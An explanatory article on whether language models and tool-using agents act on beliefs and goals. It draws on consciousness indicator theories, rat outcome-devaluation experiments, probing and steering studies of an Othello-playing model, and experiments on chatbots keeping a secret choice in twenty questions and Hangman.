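# Do language models and tool-using agents act on beliefs and goals?

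## What it takes to act on beliefs and goals

Acting on beliefs and goals means doing something because of what one believes to be true and what one wants to bring about. For example, a woman crosses the road because she believes the bakery is on the other side and she wants bread. If she had believed it was on her own side, or had wanted a newspaper instead, she would have done something else. Philosophers call this kind of behaviour intentional action.

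Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that reads as if someone with beliefs and goals had written it. Developers now also connect these models to tools and let them work on long tasks with little supervision. Whether any of these systems acts on beliefs and goals of its own is disputed. The question matters partly because, according to some theories of consciousness, something can be conscious only if it forms beliefs and uses them to choose its actions.

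### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. It reads and produces text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

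pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three candidate tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called next-token sampling, and an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds.

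A model's context window is the text it can read in a given round. It holds the user's words, any instructions from the developer and whatever the model has produced so far. The new token is the only thing passed from one round to the next that the network could not recompute from the text. Within a round, the network represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state. If a model has anything like a belief that it has not written down, researchers would have to look for it in the hidden states.

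Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network assigns to the token that comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. During this stage, the model's predictions don't affect the text it is given next, because that text is already written.

Most developers then train the model further using rewards. The model generates whole answers, which are scored by a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer, though researchers dispute how much the training changes the model.

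An agent needs one more part, the scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the model. The scaffold places a task and a list of available tools in the context window. When the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or open a file, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model generates text again. Many scaffolds also store notes and retrieve them later. A language agent is a language model and a scaffold working in a loop with an environment.

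Describing a system as "only" predicting tokens doesn't support the conclusion that it can have beliefs or the conclusion that it can't. The description specifies that the network outputs one token at a time, but not what sort of computation picks each token.

### Why a theory of consciousness needs a believer

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) used the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness to compile a list of indicators, properties that make a system a better candidate for consciousness. Their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. One of the theories they used directly concerns belief.

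Perceptual reality monitoring theory, whose advocates include the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel, starts from the fact that activity in the brain's perceptual areas has several possible sources. A cup on the table can produce this activity, but so can the memory of a cup, a dream, an expectation or random noise. According to the theory, an automatic monitor distinguishes these cases, and a perception is conscious when the monitor marks it as reliable.

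Butlin and colleagues give two reasons why the monitor isn't enough. First, conscious perception is hard to resist. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal in length but end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Advocates of the theory explain this as the persistence of a signal that feeds into a system for belief and decision, or as a strong disposition to form the matching belief. Both explanations require a system that receives the signal. Second, the monitor's tag on a perceptual signal is, by itself, just another signal. It means "real", rather than "bright" or "on the left", because the person or system as a whole tends to treat the tagged content as real when choosing what to do.

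The theory's advocates hold that relying on a perception in this way means believing it. On their demanding account of belief, the system can in principle use any belief when it examines any other belief or decides what to do. From this, Butlin and colleagues derived an indicator they call HOT-3, after the "higher-order theories" to which reality monitoring belongs. It has two clauses. The first requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which guides what the agent does. The second requires the agent to have a strong tendency to revise its beliefs to fit the results of monitoring its own states.

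The second clause presupposes a perceptual monitor, which engineers could probably build. Butlin and colleagues sketch a design in which the strength of each "real" tag controls how much a perception can influence later processing. They say the sketch addresses the second clause, not the general system for belief and action. The first clause is therefore harder to pin down, and it is relevant to language models whether or not they contain a perceptual monitor.

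Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, and Butlin and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They suggest that one plausible necessary condition for acting on beliefs and goals is selecting actions through instrumental reasoning, and that this "may be sufficient in this context". Instrumental reasoning means choosing an action by combining what one takes to be true with what one wants, as the woman on her way to the bakery does.

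The qualifier "in this context" matters because a philosopher who thinks that belief requires a language, a history of perceiving the world, or consciousness will not accept that instrumental reasoning is enough for belief. The theory requires less. Its monitor has a function as long as the system relies on the accuracy of some set of representations when it reasons about what to do, and Butlin and colleagues call such representations "belief-like". If beliefs show up in instrumental reasoning, then a test for beliefs must also take goals into account, because a belief doesn't favor any action without a goal.

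### Agency in a weaker sense

The list also contains a less demanding indicator, AE-1, defined as "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". It counts for more when the system responds flexibly to competing goals. According to Butlin and colleagues, the first clause of HOT-3 entails AE-1, because anything guided by a general system for belief and action is already an agent in the weaker sense. The reverse does not hold. They considered a separate indicator for intentional agency but dropped it because it was too close to HOT-3.

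A follow-up article by the same group, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents indicators as a way to inform how confident we should be that a particular system is conscious. On that approach, meeting AE-1 but failing HOT-3 would raise that confidence slightly, though less than meeting both would.

Definitions of agency in the weaker sense vary in how much they require. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. This includes a thermostat and AlexNet, an early neural network that labels photographs. Butlin and colleagues find this definition too broad and add three conditions.

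The system's outputs must affect its later inputs. This rules out the image classifier AlexNet, because the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. The system must also pursue goals, which means selecting outputs because they change the environment in ways that bring its goals closer. Finally, it must have learned to produce outputs that serve its goals. This condition comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued that an output is an action only if it occurs because the system itself is sensitive to the output's benefit. On his view, a plant bending towards the light isn't acting, because evolution produced the response, and neither is a thermostat, because a designer did. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is acting, because it presses the lever as a result of having got food that way before.

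Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward over a period of interaction with its environment, typically satisfies all three conditions. This is true even of its "model-free" form, where the system learns which outputs earn reward without learning what those outputs lead to. There is a strong case that such a system satisfies the basic part of AE-1, but it does not obviously have beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Researchers on animal learning have studied the same gap between learning which actions earn reward and learning what they lead to for more than forty years, and they have an experiment to test for it.

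### Outcome devaluation: goals against habits

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a sugar pellet, and after some practice it presses steadily. It may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing brings them, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. Or the behaviour may be habitual, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press because past rewards have strengthened that response. While pellets remain worth having, the rat behaves the same under both explanations.

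The two come apart when the pellet loses its value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* contains a simulation of the standard procedure that supplies convenient numbers: the food is worth 1 at first and, once poison has spoiled it, −1. A goal-directed animal works out the value of pressing afresh:

value of pressing = probability that pressing brings the food × present worth of the food

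If pressing always works, its value is 1 × 1 = 1 before the poisoning and 1 × (−1) = −1 after it. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the animal should stop pressing at the first opportunity. A habitual animal stores a single value for pressing, which starts at 1 and changes only when the animal presses and experiences the result. Suppose, for illustration, that each press moves this value a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. After n presses that each bring spoiled food, the value is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1, which first drops below zero after the seventh press. If pressing brings no food, the value falls slowly towards 0, at the same rate in a poisoned animal as in a healthy one.

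The test is based on that last case. Researchers make the outcome worthless, then let the animal press in "extinction", with no food delivered, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If poisoned animals press less than the others, they must have combined two things they learned on separate occasions.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first result of this kind in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and over several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. When tested with the lever again, now without pellets as a reward, these rats pressed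 less than rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. For these rats, at least, lever pressing depended on the pellets' current value.

Balleine and colleagues' own experiments show that the interpretation needs care. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, a chain pull and a lever press, with the order reversed for half of them. They worked first for water and then, in a single 30-minute session, for a sugar solution. Eight rats received the poison lithium chloride straight after the sugar session. The other eight received the same dose six hours later, a delay that had left the sugar's value intact in earlier work. During the sugar session, the two groups had worked at nearly the same rate (5.8 and 6.9 responses a minute on the first and second actions in one group, 5.5 and 6.5 in the other).

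In the extinction test the next day, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action, the one closest to the reward, reliably less often than the others did (F(1, 14) = 11.9, where F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them). The groups did not differ appreciably on the first action (F below 1). In a second experiment, every rat had the immediate injection, and then half tasted the sugar solution again before the test while the rest got water. Tasting the solution again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

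Balleine and colleagues take this to mean that the two actions depend on different processes. The action closest to the reward responds to the lost value through a Pavlovian process, in which learned associations with the reward drive the response. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by consuming the outcome. A drop in responding during extinction therefore does not by itself prove that an animal has reasoned from a belief and a goal, since the simpler Pavlovian process can produce that drop in actions close to the reward. A rat can also have everything it needs for an aversion and still keep performing the earlier action until it tastes the outcome again.

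The amount of training also matters. Adams found that rats press less for a devalued reward after moderate training but keep pressing after very long training, and later studies replicated the effect many times. *Stimulus control of habits* shows such a habit in rats that had learned which of two levers went with which signal. The experimenters used lithium chloride to make some of the rats averse to the sucrose pellets, and gave the controls harmless salt. The poisoned rats ate far fewer pellets. In extinction, when pressing produced no pellets, both groups still pressed the correct lever for each signal to a similar extent, and the analysis found no effect of devaluation. Once pellets arrived again, the poisoned rats pressed less than the controls, so their aversion affected their pressing only after the pellets returned.

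Long practice does not always have this result. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), rats were trained on schedules where the reward depended on the number of presses, and their goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that extended training made mice's lever pressing insensitive to devaluation, while their licking and checks for food stayed sensitive. The evidence in people is even less clear. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. It suggests that telling participants a reward has lost its value, as some of these experiments did, may itself push them into goal-directed thinking.

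"Goal-directed" and "habitual" therefore describe a particular behaviour after a particular kind of training. One animal can show both kinds of behaviour within a few seconds. I see no reason to expect a language model to be more uniform than a mouse, so a finding about one of its behaviours may not apply to another.

### Four questions

Taken together, HOT-3, the conditions for minimal agency and the devaluation experiments suggest four questions to ask about a language model or a language agent:

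1. Does a state that stands for how things are cause the output?
2. Does a separate state stand for what the system is to achieve?
3. Does the output depend on the two together, so that it changes without retraining when either one changes?
4. Do outputs change later inputs, and has success in that loop shaped the system?

These can be shortened to a belief role, a goal role, a combination of the two, and a loop with an environment. They are a working standard drawn from the sources above, not an official test, and they don't rely on a model's descriptions of itself. Butlin and colleagues distrust purely behavioural tests of consciousness because developers can train AI systems to mimic human behaviour even though the systems work very differently. The same worry applies to a chatbot's remarks about what it believes or wants.

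To play the belief role, a state must affect what the model does, not just contain information. Researchers can often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information out of hidden states, but this shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, they use steering, which means changing the hidden states during a run and checking whether the output changes to match. If the state is a sentence in the context window or in an agent's stored notes, they can edit the sentence. The best evidence comes from false content. Someone who is mistaken about which side of the road the bakery is on walks to the wrong side, and a state that plays the belief role should likewise cause errors in the output when it is wrong.

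To play the goal role, a state must be separate from the system's beliefs about how the world works. The habitual rat's single stored value for pressing combines how the world works with what is worth having, so one can't change without the other. In a language model, the obvious candidate for a separate goal state is an instruction in the context window. A lasting tendency that reward training has left in the weights might be another, but a tendency to bring about an outcome is not in itself a representation of that outcome.

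Devaluation experiments test this combination in animals. "Without retraining" means that the weights stay fixed. New text in the context window is allowed, since a language model has hardly any other way of learning that something has changed. To match extinction, that text may state the new fact or goal but may not include examples of the behaviour that would now be appropriate, because the model could simply copy them. (In 2026 researchers tested HOT-3 itself experimentally, using conflicting facts.) The suspicion about human participants applies to language models with some force, because nearly every devaluation they undergo is an instructed one. A model might respond perfectly when told that a goal has changed, yet carry on as before when it has to infer the change from events.

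A language model is literally in a feedback loop, since each token it samples becomes part of its next input. But this loop returns only the model's own output, while a loop with an environment requires a response from something else, such as a user, a search engine or a program that crashes. A second question is whether success in such a loop shaped the model. It did not shape a base model, which learned from text that its predictions did not affect. Reward training comes closer, and how close depends on whether the rewarded episodes end with a single answer or include a long exchange with an environment.

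A thermostat does rather well on these questions. It has a temperature reading, a separate setting for the target temperature, and a switch that depends on both. The heating responds to a change in either without any rewiring, and then changes the next reading. The thermostat fails outright only on the second half of the loop question, because its response was built in by a designer rather than learned from success. It is also narrow, since it can register only one fact and serve only one goal. HOT-3 requires a *general* system, in which any belief might in principle bear on any decision, so a "yes" on the combination counts for more when it covers a wider variety of facts and goals.

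## Plain next-token prediction: a model trained on Othello moves

A base model is the simplest system to ask the four questions about, because it has learned only to predict existing text. In the best-known experiment on what such a model represents, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello instead of English. The world those moves describe is an 8×8 board, so researchers can check exactly what the model has learned about it.

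### The training objective

For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if every one of these probabilities were 1, and it grows as they shrink.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three squares: C5 and D6, which are legal opening moves in Othello, and the corner A1, which isn't. Early in training, a model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, and therefore probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The game in the training data opened with D6, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. The algorithm raises the score of D6 in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that square's probability. With a step size of 1, the scores become 1.33, 1.76 and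 −0.09, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.60. Real training changes the weights rather than the scores, in far smaller steps and over many games at once. If half the games open with C5 and half with D6, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and A1 a probability of 0.

A program picks a move from the updated probabilities by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.36 gives C5, one from 0.36 to 0.91 gives D6, and one above 0.91 gives A1. A draw of 0.40 therefore gives D6.

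During training, no move is drawn from the model's predictions. Even if the model favoured C5, its next input contains D6, because that is the move in the recorded game. The model therefore fails the first condition of minimal agency, that outputs affect later inputs. It also fails the other two, because it can't select outputs for their effect on an environment, or learn to do so, if they have no effect. It does learn from feedback, but the feedback only measures how well its predictions fit the recorded games.

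### Reading the board

In Othello, each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which can change many times during a game and which a list of moves doesn't include.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer language model on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board, or even the information that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

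On games it had not seen, the top prediction of the model trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship model and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

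They then trained probes to tell from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe in this experiment was powerful enough to compute the board itself, and that the model didn't compute it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how this could happen. The hidden states might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to work out the board. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, because the same kind of probe had an error of about 26 per cent on an untrained network,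 which also preserves some information about the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suspected that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so the model needs to track only which discs belong to the player about to move. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports almost the same result, about 99.4 per cent on 1,000 new games. A weighted sum is too simple to work out the state of an Othello board from the moves, so the model must have done most of that computation.

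### Changing the board

Even if a probe can read the board from the model's hidden states, the model might never use that information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the hidden states during a run until the probe's output showed a different board, for instance with one disc switched from white to black. Changing a single layer wasn't enough because later layers could partly restore the true colour from unedited information about earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the change in each remaining layer.

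If a board had N legal moves after the edit, the researchers took the model's N most probable moves and counted how many illegal moves it included and how many legal moves it left out. Judged against the altered boards, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. The second set of 1,000 cases is stronger evidence because it used boards that no legal game can reach. There the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned which moves tend to follow these positions, since they never occur.

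Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction, such as "mine", to the hidden states at each layer, which left 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also erased a disc by adding "empty", which left 0.02 mistakes. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), later work on chess reached similar conclusions.

The first of the four questions is whether the model has a state that represents how things are and causes its output. The model's representation of the board is such a state, and it also passes the harder test of guiding the output when it is false. When it has the wrong colour for the disc on E6, the model predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were that colour.

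### Legal moves without a reason to win

The program that generated the games picked moves at random, so the games don't favour winning. Black's four possible openings are equally common, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.25. A model that has learned this perfectly has no preference among the openings. It represents the board in detail but has no goal in the game.

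The championship model is a less clear case, because it was trained on games between people who wanted to win. Li and colleagues compared the two models by changing one square at a time in each model's internal representation of the board and measuring how much this lowered the probability of its top move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the championship model, which they take as a sign that it had learned to make strategically good moves.

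The championship model may only have learned to predict people who make good moves. The players wanted to win, and the model could reproduce the effects of that desire without having a goal state, much as some researchers think language models simulate characters. A hidden state that represented winning would be better evidence of a goal. If researchers found one and reversed it, and good moves turned into bad ones across many positions, that state would play something like the role of a goal. Li and colleagues' experiments didn't look for such a state.

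We also can't run the usual devaluation test on either model. That would require telling the model that the player with *fewer* discs now wins, which can't be expressed in a vocabulary of 60 squares. Only training on new games could change what the model does. We should therefore conclude that neither model combines beliefs with goals, or at best that we can't tell, however accurately the model represents the board.

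### Could accurate prediction be the goal?

Perhaps the model does have the goal of predicting well. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection and argue that optimisation "creates a clear sense of a goal" in both. They use the comparison to defend the claim that language models represent things, but it would also support the idea that the model has this goal.

The comparison gives the network a function, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. A goal role also requires some state in the system that represents what the system is to achieve. The loss doesn't meet this requirement because it is part of the training program. The network never receives it as an input, and nothing computes it when the trained model generates moves.

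A model that aimed at accurate prediction would, when its own moves became its input, prefer moves that led to games with few choices, just as a forecaster who cared only about accuracy and could influence the weather would have a reason to make it monotonous. Training on fixed text never rewards this preference. A model with the lowest possible loss gives such moves exactly the probability they have in the training games, and next-token sampling then picks them that often. If researchers found a base model drifting towards easily predicted text more than its training text would lead them to expect, that would be some evidence that it aims at accurate prediction. For now, accurate prediction looks like what shaped the model rather than something it aims at, much as past rewards shape a rat's habit.

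Some philosophers would conclude that the model's representation of the board isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On that view, a system without desires has no beliefs, whatever it represents. Butlin and colleagues' term "belief-like" doesn't quite fit either, since they reserve it for representations that a system relies on when it reasons about what to do. On these accounts, the Othello model's board state plays only part of the role of a belief.

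### When good predictions hide a bad map

A model can predict well without having an accurate picture of whatever produced its text. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game played on a board with seven columns and a thousand rows, where players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

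Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the first, the model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. In the second, the model should identify which continuations are possible after one sequence but not after another that leads to a different state. The first test is severe, because a single token can cause a failure. They sampled up to 30 long continuations after one sequence, and the model failed if it gave any token in them a probability below 1 per cent after the other sequence.

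They trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections, and also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello models. A perfect model would score 1 on both tests.

| Training data | Next token legal | Same-state test | Different-state test (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
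| Manhattan, random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 94.83% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Linear probes could still read the current intersection from the Manhattan models' hidden states more than 90 per cent of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the result.

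The errors in the maps also showed in the models' behaviour. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its journeys. When the experimenters replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, it completed 66 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it completed only 6 per cent. The random-walk model coped far better, completing 74 per cent of its journeys even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal ones.

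The Othello model behind the famous result passes the tests in this work, which people often cite as evidence against world models in general. With half its moves randomly replaced, it still finished 99 per cent of games legally, while the championship model finished only 5 per cent legally with a tenth of its moves replaced. So the evidence for a belief role stands for the model that supplied most of it, but is much weaker for the championship model. The models that passed were trained on more varied data, and usually more of it. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the "simulated traffic" model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the "shortest routes" model and did no better on the same-state test.

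Human writing is more like championship games than random ones, because people write with purposes and cover only a narrow part of what they could have written. This is a reason for caution about extending the Othello result to ordinary language models. Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the seating, but scored 0.21 on the same-state test. It would accept a further statement after one set of clues and reject it after another set that left the same seatings open. Later models may well do better, but tests should check for a gap between solving the puzzle and keeping track of the possibilities.

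Even the successful Othello model doesn't always work out the full board before predicting legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates the board and then predicts legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a rule of thumb about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. The board still matters there, because editing it in late positions changed the moves almost as reliably as before (0.112 mistakes, against 1.988 without the edit). The model seems to use the board and some shortcuts in parallel.

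None of this shows that a model needs a perfect map to have states that play the role of beliefs. Someone can believe that the bakery is across the road, act on that belief, and still give bad directions from the station. But incoherence counts against the generality that HOT-3 requires, because a model that treats two routes to the same corner as leading to different places isn't combining what it represents.

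### Statistics and beliefs

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the Othello model maintains an internal representation of the board rather than exploiting superficial statistics. Sceptics, by contrast, often say that a language model has only learned the statistics of its training text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a well-known version of this view, the "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues, which holds that these models reproduce patterns of words without representing anything the words are about.

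That choice depends on the word "superficial", because everything the Othello model does is learned statistics, in the sense that training fitted its probabilities to the frequencies of moves in a set of games. This describes the model's outputs but not how it computes them. Either a long list of correlations between moves or a procedure that keeps track of the board might produce the right probabilities. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, representing the world can be a good means of predicting the next word. They describe a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock). It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones, and it learned a general method only after much more training. It was equally accurate on the training examples at both stages, although it computed the answers in quite different ways.

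So a model can rely on statistics and also have beliefs. A harder objection is that beliefs have nothing left to explain, because the weights and the input already determine every probability the model outputs.

Taken strictly, this argument would also rule out useful explanations in psychology. A complete account of a rat's neurons would presumably leave nothing unexplained either, yet psychologists still learn something when they find that its lever pressing depends on the present value of the pellets. A higher-level description is worth having if it correctly predicts what happens in untried cases, and does so more simply than the details would. For the Othello model, "it represents E6 as black" replaces a calculation with 25 million weights and predicts which moves will change when a researcher edits the model's representation of that square. It works even for impossible boards, which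 the move frequencies in the training games don't cover. For the Manhattan models trained on shortest routes, "it knows the map" makes the wrong prediction as soon as there is a detour, so the sceptic's description is better there.

This supports the word "representation" more than the word "belief". A belief can serve different goals. The woman's belief about the bakery, for example, would be just as useful if she wanted to avoid the place. The Othello model uses its represented board for only one purpose. Researchers could test whether such a board can serve different goals by training one model on skilled play in both ordinary Othello and a reversed version in which the player with fewer discs wins, with an extra token at the start to mark the version. If the model used a single represented board for both versions, and swapping that token were enough to change its moves, the board would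 be guiding its choices together with something very like a goal.

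## Choices not yet written down: twenty questions and rhyming verse

The Othello model works out each move from the current board, so it never has to decide anything in advance. People often do, as when the woman decides on the bakery before she steps off the kerb, and her decision determines where she looks and when she crosses. A language model can do something similar only if a choice that isn't yet in the text can affect the tokens that follow. Two well-known cases give opposite results. In twenty questions, a chatbot says it has chosen an object when it hasn't. When a model writes a line of rhyming verse, it has often picked the last word before it produces the first.

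### The object in twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot playing the first role. It answers every question sensibly, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A person who had thought of a cat at the start would say "cat" each time.

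Next-token sampling explains how this can happen. Suppose the answers so far establish that the object is an animal, smaller than a person and common in houses. When the user asks what it was, the network reads the conversation and computes probabilities for the next word, say 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "hamster". The program draws a random number, gets 0.62 and prints "dog". When the user regenerates the reply, the program deletes "dog", and the network reads the same conversation and computes the same probabilities. This time the program draws 0.17 and prints "cat". The program sampled each earlier "yes" or "no" in the same way. Each had to fit the answers already given, and it ruled out some objects without picking one.

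Sampling alone doesn't rule out a secret choice. The hidden states at the words "I've thought of something" might strongly favour "cat", and the network can use them in every later round. But identical text produces identical hidden states, so if they had fixed the choice, "cat" would have a probability near 1 when the model reveals its object, and almost every rerun would produce it. If reruns produce different objects, the hidden states hadn't fixed the choice.

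The reruns would also agree if the program always took the most probable token, whether or not the model had chosen early. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask the questions. After every answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the model which one it had picked. Where they could, they also removed the randomness from the model's replies.

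The models' picks kept changing as the conversation went on. GPT-4o named a different number on 43 per cent of turns and a different thing on 23 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn but changed the thing on only 12 per cent. In every condition for which Luo and colleagues report the figure, at least 94 per cent of conversations contained a change. Letting the models reason in writing first made some more consistent and others less so. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

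Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, with four models that each chose the secret word. After four turns they split the game into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. The models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they had only the visible conversation, and in 82 to 98 per cent when the researchers also kept each model's private chain of thought in the context window from turn to turn, which ordinary chat interfaces don't do.

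So these models can stick to a choice once they have a record of it. Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out that a chatbot could write the object down in a monologue the user doesn't see. That avoids the puzzle, because the choice is then in the text, hidden only from the user.

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that no system working only from the visible conversation can leave more than one secret possible and still answer consistently with the secret. Two games could have the same conversation so far but different secrets, "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. The correct answer to "Does it bark?" differs between them. The system receives the same text in both games and gives the same probabilities to each answer, so it cannot reliably answer correctly in both.

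The argument assumes that the secret can differ while the conversation stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a model that always derives "cat" from the same opening message. That model would answer every question as if the secret were "cat", and a user who knew only the rules of the game would still have to guess. The proof therefore rules out a free choice that leaves no trace, but not one that the text determines. The failure on Hangman is an experimental finding about particular models.

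### Characters with beliefs

Shanahan and colleagues use the game to illustrate their more general view that a chatbot is like a performer in improvised theatre. The developer's instructions describe a helpful assistant, the model continues the text as such a character would, and the conversation narrows down who the character is. Many characters may fit the text at any moment, in the same way that many objects fit the answers in the game. Shanahan and colleagues call the model and its sampling program a "simulator" and deny that it has beliefs, goals or agency of its own. A character can at least appear to have them if the performance is convincing.

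Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that such characters are more than an appearance. People write because they believe some things and want others, so a model that predicts their text well has to infer those beliefs and wants, and the inferences then shape the text it produces. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without author labels. From the hidden state at the fifth token of a new article, a linear probe identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When he started the model in the average hidden state for the first type of author, 89 per cent of its text matched that type's beliefs.

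The model as a whole believes neither set of statements, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Andreas attributes the beliefs to the author it is modelling at the time. He finds something similar in larger models. In work he reviews, a language model gave true answers to about 38 per cent of a set of trick questions under a standard prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. The Professor Smith prompt gave no information about the questions, so the model already had some of the knowledge it needed, and used it when doing so fit the character.

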